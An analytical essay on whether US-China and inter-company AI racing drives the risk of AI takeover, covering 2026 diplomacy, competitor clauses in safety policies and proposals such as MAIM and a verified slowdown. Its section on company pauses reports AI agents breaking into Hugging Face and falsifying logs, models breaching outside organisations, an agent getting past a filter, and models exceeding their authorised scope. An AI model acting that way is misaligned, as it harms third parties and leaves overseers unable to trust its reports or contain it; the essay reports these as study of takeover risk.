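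For US officials, winning the AI race doesn't always mean reaching superintelligence first. Trump's administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so when he said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", he was talking about AI in general. According to Lu, some of President Biden's officials were closer to the scenarios' assumptions. They thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and that whoever got there first would dominate, which was partly why they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump's advisers have disagreed about this. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent a distraction that events had proved wrong, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

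Competition for market share can still make companies rush. But a government that fears its companies will lose market share has much less reason to risk an AI takeover than one that fears permanent domination by an enemy. Critics writing in Lawfare add that the word "race" implies a finish line, which military AI doesn't have, and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to competitors. Neither point rules out a sudden decisive lead, but anyone who expects one has to explain why that knowledge would stop leaking.

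The heads of the leading American companies hold the stronger version of the belief. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that both Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Washington could therefore be competing for customers while the companies it encourages are trying to build AGI, a far more dangerous technology.

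### Signs that China may be joining

Chinese companies' AI goals are more ambitious than the state's plans. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to develop AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but do not yet take the leap to superintelligence seriously. Chinese researchers disagree about the route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think a truly general AI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

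Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China's modest aims are a choice. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese labs are short of computing power, and that Anthropic's Mythos model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some have said they may never catch up. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks money is also a constraint. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

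Kennedy and Remler explain the same behaviour differently, so they would expect different results if China obtained many more chips. If China prefers practical applications, most of the chips should go to factories, hospitals and offices. If a shortage of chips is holding it back, its laboratories should begin much larger training runs. Until then, the state's documents and its companies' ambitions could both be sincere. Sheehan says many people in Washington can't believe that China isn't aiming for AGI, and wonder about a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". A large secret programme would need chips that Chinese companies complain of lacking, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

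### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead depend on the measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in the thirteen months to early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on an index that combines many tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's newest model scored 58 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Xiaomi, its own model had the best Chinese score, about 46.

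Public tests may understate the lead of a company that keeps its best system private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because they can't measure it. They may also overstate the abilities of distilled models, which are cheaper models trained on a better one's answers. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but it didn't accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. Distillation is a much weaker form of the theft in *AI 2027*, because the copier never gets the original model.

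The United States has a much larger advantage in computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that it hosted about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, but China's is close to the 12 per cent that *AI 2027* gives it.

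Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". The gap between American companies may matter more for a safety decision than the US lead over China. Under the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, a company seven months ahead could finish a four-month investigation even if it regarded a Chinese victory as no better than a disaster. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were level on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. If either company cared much about being beaten by the other, it would have almost no time to investigate under the formula.

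The seven-month figure is an average for released models, and a company about to automate its own research might expect the gap to close or widen very quickly. But if the figure is roughly right, the American company that most needs time to investigate its model is more likely to worry about another American company than about China.

### People who were wrong about being in a race

*Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield for people who worry about AI, describes two people who were mistaken about a race. One was Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and in 1939 he helped draft the warning letter that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt. Germany decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build a bomb, but the Allies became confident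 of this only in late 1944. The Manhattan Project continued, and Szilard failed to persuade the US government not to drop the bomb on Japanese cities.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at RAND in the late 1950s. Like most of his colleagues, he believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and he was so sure war was near that he didn't join the pension scheme. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about forty.

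Szilard and Ellsberg were well informed and meant well, and neither had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Secrecy on both sides kept them from learning the truth until other people controlled the weapons. Belfield advises checking whether a race exists before joining it, and that advice applies to claims like Altman's in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project.

These cases show that experts can sincerely believe in a race and be badly wrong, but not how often this happens, because Belfield chose them as examples of overestimation. American intelligence also made the opposite mistake. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would probably get its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Acting on a mistaken belief can also make it true. The Soviet Union went on to build missiles quickly in the 1960s and had more than the United States by about 1970.

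Belief in a race with China may already be having a similar effect. The American government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. The plan's opening line describes the country as in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was there, reported that a Chinese participant at one of the conference's meetings said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

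### The diplomacy of 2026

Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed the dangers of AI at length in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. American delegates wanted to talk about AI escaping control, but people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated this as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

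The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026. Then Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed officials in both capitals, and Trump raised the subject when he visited Beijing in May. The two governments have described each of their meetings since then slightly differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
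|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump discussed "guardrails" with Xi; the White House didn't confirm any new talks | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, late September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails", and people involved in all military decisions that use AI | Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

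Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former US officials also valued talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this, which may make them less willing to say much.

#### Xi's warnings and the refusal to slow down

In June 2026 Xi warned of "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries must keep it under human control. Similar concerns had appeared in official documents for nearly two years. enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου*, a Greek version of a Reuters report, describes a safety framework that Chinese regulators oversaw in September 2024, four months after the Geneva meeting. According to the framework, a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A longer version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap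 in intelligence. The Chinese delegation's attitude in Geneva may therefore have been more a reaction to who was raising the danger than disbelief in it.

Other Chinese officials stress other dangers. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay about AI and security that didn't mention human extinction. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, observes that Chen's main concern was that deepfakes and influence campaigns could undermine social stability, followed by cyberattacks.

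Chinese officials also rejected the idea of slowing down. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to pace their work, and Altman agreed. Two days later the state newspaper China Daily called their appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Global Times, another state paper, called it a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had also urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible.

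In September 2026, the heads of two American companies wanted to slow down, and both governments refused. AI 2027 describes almost the opposite, with China asking for a pause and OpenBrain's leaders persuading the President to refuse. The Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario is a better match, because in it a company asks for limits and both governments continue their research.

China's position also fits the models in which a losing state wants to keep catching up, and gives little support to the idea that a state that is behind will ask for a pause. A pause would lock in the American lead, so the Chinese government could oppose one even if it feared losing control of AI. China might become more likely to offer a pause if its leaders thought the gap was about to become permanent, which is when it offers one in AI 2027.

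#### The September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the meeting. The two-day summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments then published separate texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, a session in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also said that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

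Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had already done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentioned accidental attacks on hospitals. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force had only just begun considering whether companies should have to report such incidents.

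EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the channel was still under development, along with a plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. A shared test might help a government that wanted to examine its own models. But there would probably be nothing to report through the channel in the invented case, where a company only has a suspicion about its model and no accident has happened.

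#### Shenzhen and afterwards

A few days before Trump and Xi met again, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article about a possible "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs quotes Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Given the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, it seems to give an existing concern more prominence rather than raise a new one.

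Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met Xi later that day. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

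China's account of the meeting is brief. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it describes a proposal by Xi, not an agreement about military decisions. Xi had said almost exactly the same thing in July.

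Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The White House didn't respond to Frudd's request for comment on the agreement.

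Bessent said that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, but he limited the ban on autonomous AI to "major military actions", and what counts as major could be disputed. On 30 September the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China in the same weeks as the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

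Relations otherwise improved. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that Washington sought "strategic stability" and wasn't trying to strangle China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that military officials from both countries had met twice in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters. Progress on a written understanding to prevent accidents was slow. None of these military talks were about AI. The leaders' next chance to settle the guardrails was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

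Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on the US and Chinese governments both fearing that they could lose control of AI. By December 2026 both leaders had said in public that AI needed human control, which the two governments were not saying jointly two years earlier. But in September Trump had called the most serious warnings a conspiracy, and he still expected the winner of the race to win everything. Chinese officials had no reason yet to think that he feared American companies' models more than Chinese ones.

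### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Companies have made their safety rules depend on competition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version adopted on 24 February 2026 drops this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be American or Chinese. The new policy is close to the rule that *Racing to the Precipice* derives for a company trying to win, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

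The 2024 version of the same policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly what it is doing, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

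The argument for these competitor clauses is much stronger for misuse than for takeover. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's unprotected model, a second company achieves little by protecting its own. But one company's misaligned model doesn't make another's harmless, and in several scenarios the two AIs cooperate. The misuse argument therefore gives a company little reason to keep running a model it distrusts.

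The clauses show that executives expect competition to limit their caution and want permission to act on that. They also let a company justify continuing in exactly the situation that the scenarios describe. But a company that is allowed to continue may still choose not to, and these companies acted rather differently when their models misbehaved in 2026.

### When the companies stopped

In July 2026, during what was meant to be a safety test, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Over the next two months, both companies stopped some of their work.

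| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Late September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and use of its best models with tools | An agent got past internet controls during training |
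| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted limits |

OpenAI described the August measures in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

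The pauses suggest that a close rival doesn't always prevent a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level, and Anthropic launched a stronger model on 22 September. Days later, OpenAI still announced its broadest pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but also cited Meta's delay of a model over safety concerns.

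Conditions also made it easier to stop. Outsiders had already seen the harm, so the evidence didn't depend on a safety team's interpretation of odd test results. OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and the risk of further embarrassing incidents. Its main rival had also stopped some work in August, so each company had less to lose by pausing. The reported pauses lasted weeks, compared with four months in the invented case. None required a company to give up its lead for long to settle a doubt it could have kept to itself.

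OpenAI's September pause comes closest to the decision about Agent-4 because it covered internal use as well as training. The company said it would stop running its most capable models with tools, a category it defined broadly. An AI that does research needs tools to run code and experiments, so the pause would have interrupted much of the work that makes such a model valuable to its developer. OpenAI decided this without a government order.

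OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, which makes it untrusted in the sense used here. The cancellation is less informative than it may seem, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it for its own programming and research, and in AI 2027 the danger comes from that internal use.

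OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. On 28 September, after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's previous model. Customers received a different version, with the safeguards on. OpenAI still released a model with a tendency to exceed its instructions, relying on outer controls to contain it. This doesn't show that competition drove the release, since OpenAI might have judged the controls good enough and released the model on the same day without a rival.

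Public evidence is also biased towards restraint. Companies announce pauses, partly because the announcements reassure regulators and customers. A company that kept using a suspicious model because a competitor was two months behind would have good reason not to announce it, and might record the decision internally as a judgement about safety. To find out whether rivalry drove such a decision, somebody would need the meeting minutes, the estimate of the competitor's progress that executives saw, and the safety team's advice.

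## Would ending the race prevent a takeover?

Suppose a company's minutes showed that executives had kept a doubtful model running because they feared a rival. The company might still have lost control of an AI without that rival. People who blame racing for takeover may mean that takeover would not happen without a race, or only that a race makes it more likely. If the chance of takeover were 20 per cent with a race and 15 per cent without one, racing would account for a quarter of the risk. Ending the race would be well worth doing, but most of the risk would remain.

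Ending the race might greatly reduce the chance of a takeover by 2035 without changing the chance by 2100. Such a delay would prevent a takeover only if people used the extra years well, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether they could.

### Whoever builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think racing plays only a small part in the disaster they expect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers don't choose an AI's goals, but only adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, after which people invented sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly misdirected goals would pursue them at humanity's expense, and that nobody could stop it.

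That argument applies no matter who builds the AI or how hurried they are. A careful monopolist using today's methods would get the same result as two superpowers racing out of fear, perhaps some years later. On this view, rivalry matters mainly because it makes a ban harder to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes such a ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use current, safe AI. Governments would cap the number of calculations used in training runs and track AI chips to check compliance, since neither country would trust the other's word.

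A delay could prevent a takeover, not just postpone it, if researchers used the time to find better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in principle, since they limit their claim to techniques like the current ones. But they argue that engineers usually learn from failures, and that nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence to learn from it.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI down. One reader argued in the comments that even if only Washington and Beijing had a very efficient recipe for superintelligence and both kept it from everybody else, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of extinction within three years. Another commenter suspected that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use the delay to raise human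 intelligence. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by the proposed amount within 30 years would be almost impossible.

Audits for hidden goals could produce evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. One team would plant a goal in a model, and another would try to find and remove it without being told what it was. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, the prediction would look weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would hide its goals better than any model in the tests, and no experiment on weaker systems can fully rule that out. Their view of racing is easier to check. Two teams could train models with the same methods but different deadlines. If the unhurried team's models turned out much better aligned, haste would be affecting the outcome as well as its timing.

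### Losing control without a sprint

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and workers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes each replacement sensible for whoever makes it, as in Critch's Production Web story. *Against racing to AGI* lists this process as a catastrophe in its own right, one that could happen even if every system did what its users intended.

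Ending the rivalry between the United States and China would remove one source of pressure to hand decisions to AI, the fear of falling behind militarily, but the commercial pressure would remain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money, an explanation that doesn't depend on a foreign enemy. If companies also stopped competing, this would happen much more slowly, although people might still hand over decisions for convenience.

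People with obedient AI systems could use them to notice the problem and vote for a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would have to change course through the same institutions that are ceasing to depend on them. This is plausible for a state that could tax AI companies and ignore everyone else, but less so while most people still work and pay taxes. If an industry automated most of its decisions and then gave some of them back to people without losing out to competitors, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Steady wages and tax receipts from ordinary workers long after AI had begun doing much of the work would also count against it.

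Whether this counts as an AI takeover is debatable, because people might accept each system's goals and reject only what the systems did together.

### Racing as an added danger

Rendall and colleagues hold that racing itself makes people more likely to lose control of AI. Some of their reasons also appear in the formal models, such as that racers take time and money from safety work. Two of the colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, make a less familiar argument in *Against racing to AGI* about the safety research that racers rely on.

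In a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a capability frontier, meaning how capable its best AI is, and a safety range, meaning how capable an AI it could handle safely. Tests and forecasts show when the frontier is about to leave the range, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop. Much safety research produces warnings of this kind, including tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals. If competition makes stopping impossible, that research loses most of its value.

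Racing also leaves less time for research at each stage. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have six months instead of a year to study the newest model and use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it. As a result, they know less at each level of capability than they otherwise would.

*Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing isn't in a state's own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs a supporter of racing would accept, then revise them in two steps. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter.

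| Outcome for one state | Supporter of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the final numbers, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does equally well by racing or holding back. If there is any chance that the rival will race, the state does better by racing. The table therefore doesn't justify restraint by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the claims that racing provokes the other side to race and that agreements or threats can discourage a rival who is tempted to race. Their case would be considerably stronger if they included the possibility that extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory.

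Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need advanced models, both to study and as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many dangers need political remedies, such as laws and treaties, which faster AI progress can't speed up. That answer works better for misuse or war than for takeover by a misaligned AI, where the technical problem is central. Their argument about stopping after a warning is stronger for takeover.

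Rendall and colleagues don't claim that takeover requires a race. Developers can give an AI the wrong goals without any competitor, and apparent success with early systems could make a government complacent. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each had a 1 per cent chance of recklessly going ahead, the chance that at least one would is slightly better than even. Most of the 72 probably couldn't afford to build such a system, but the calculation shows why peace between two governments might not prevent a takeover.

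Their claim about racing would be much weaker if companies with a comfortable lead deployed doubtful models just as quickly as companies with a rival close behind. Researchers could compare how long developers test a model before using it internally, and whether that time shrinks after a competitor's release. The companies hold most of the records researchers would need. The pauses of 2026 are modest evidence against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work while they were roughly level.

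### A lead to spend on safety

Amodei agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he wants democracies to keep a lead over China while they slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him, because nobody could learn much about dangerous agents from models too weak to act as agents. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

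He proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wants governments to stop sales of advanced chips to China, catch smugglers and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models.

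According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei concedes that the size of democracies' lead limits how much they can slow down, as in the formula s = Δ/e. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner had already imagined that the United States could use up part of its lead during the most dangerous period.

Limits on American companies' computing power would shorten their lead over Chinese developers but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind. If American companies lost a year of progress and Chinese progress continued unchanged, China would end up about five or six months ahead. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, because Chinese companies save effort by following close behind. Without that help, they would be 13 or 14 months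 behind.

Another option is to keep developing models but delay their release for more testing. Chinese companies learn from newer models, and a six-month delay would hold those models back from them for about six months too, so the gap might hardly change. However, the delay wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, and it would do little to reduce the risk from a model that a company was already using for its own research.

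Other estimates suggest that the United States has room to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a more cautious tenfold advantage and estimates that the rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If these figures are right, the fear that any caution would hand victory to China is exaggerated, and Amodei's plan depends less on widening the lead than he suggests.

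A lead also doesn't make anyone slow down. In AI 2027's race ending, the President has a growing lead and uses it to refuse a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety, which encourages other companies to race. Efforts to widen the lead may also make China less willing to negotiate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses Roussel and colleagues' model to place Amodei's proposal in the Subversion world, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. It argues that the laggard stops when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting off its chips doesn't achieve that.

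Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why Americans would still control an AI so powerful that it made factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. If they wouldn't, an American lead only determines which country loses control first. Amodei could reply that the lead is meant to give time to solve that problem before such an AI exists. That reply would fail if the extra time did little to help, for example if companies spent six more months on each model and evaluators found as many serious faults afterwards as before.

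Without a foreign rival, Amodei's democracies could take as long as they liked, but his main worries would remain. AI would still be helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not responding to China. American companies would also still compete with one another, and Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe rivalry as a possible safeguard. They accept that fear of losing the race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. But like Katzke and Futerman, they think rivals might attack a project nearing superintelligence through secret sabotage, hacking or, as a last resort, bombing. They argue that expecting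 such attacks would deter states from trying to build it, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea of deterring rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their data centres deserves attention, but they doubt that such deterrence could last. Sabotaging large data centres wouldn't stop progress in algorithms and chips, which might eventually make those data centres unnecessary. Companies could also use AI to strengthen their defences until hacking no longer worked, leaving missile strikes as the only threat. The threat also deters only if each side believes that the other takes superintelligence seriously enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power risking war with another over activity that looks harmless, although they think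 an obvious, rapid leap in capability might change that.

Deterrence might also encourage developers to build AI systems that seek power, because each side would want systems that could police its rival and prevail against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how large this effect would be, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway. They also point out in defence of deterrence that a race carries a risk of nuclear escalation too, and that even a temporary halt would give alignment researchers more time. They can't say whether deterrence or racing is more dangerous.

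Ending the race would give officials less reason to take risks, but it would also remove rivals' threats to stop a reckless project. Takeover might become more or less likely, depending on whether the remaining developers chose to be cautious.

The deterrence theory would be wrong if a state openly approached superintelligence and a rival with the means to interfere did nothing. American companies said in 2026 that AI was beginning to help build its successors, and China responded publicly with accusations and talks. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, since sabotage might be secret and Chinese officials may not think superintelligence is close.

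### A verified slowdown

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China slow down together. In its scenario, a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI gradually and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work, which is almost the reverse of the secret projects in AI 2027.

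*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a cautious decade in which researchers solve alignment and governments spread the power that AI brings. The plan treats racing as a loss of time, and it doesn't depend on anyone having a lead. Without rivalry, governments could skip the most difficult part, checking on each other, but they would still have to hold their own companies to the slower pace.

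Critics of Plan A focus on what inspectors could miss. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that restricting data centres wouldn't help if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another answered that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, but the first commenter also wanted penalties for sharing new results. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

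Another commenter noted that suppressing research also creates a danger. If computing power keeps growing while governments hold algorithms back, a forbidden discovery would have far more hardware to run on. A reply to a similar worry in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden breakthroughs needing very little computing power have been rare. That is reassuring about any single year, but less so about a decade in which people have a strong motive to look for such a breakthrough.

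Past treaties show why verification matters. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other states couldn't detect from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. If both governments also had a cheap way to build superintelligence, each would have to refrain even though the other could cheat undetected. A commenter called this much harder than agreeing to the deal.

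These weaknesses could show up before anyone signed a treaty. The two governments could each hide a training run and let the other's inspectors look for it. If the inspectors usually failed, the governments couldn't verify a slowdown. The plan would also be weaker if a small laboratory matched the leading models with a hundredth of their computing power, or if several slower years passed without clear progress in alignment.

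Even a successful slowdown could leave people exposed to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. In Plan A the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Institutions therefore stop depending on most people's labour during the cautious decade. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much less dramatic. Smaller effects would also slow the transfer of power to AI.

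### What would remain without a race

The table compares ending only the rivalry between the two governments with ending both that rivalry and competition between companies. The entries are inferences from each argument, since most of the writers don't answer the question in this form.

| Position | Takeover risk if only the US–China rivalry ended | Takeover risk if companies stopped racing too |
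|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost the same, but later; a ban becomes easier | Almost the same, unless methods change |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Rendall and colleagues | Lower | Lower still, but not zero |
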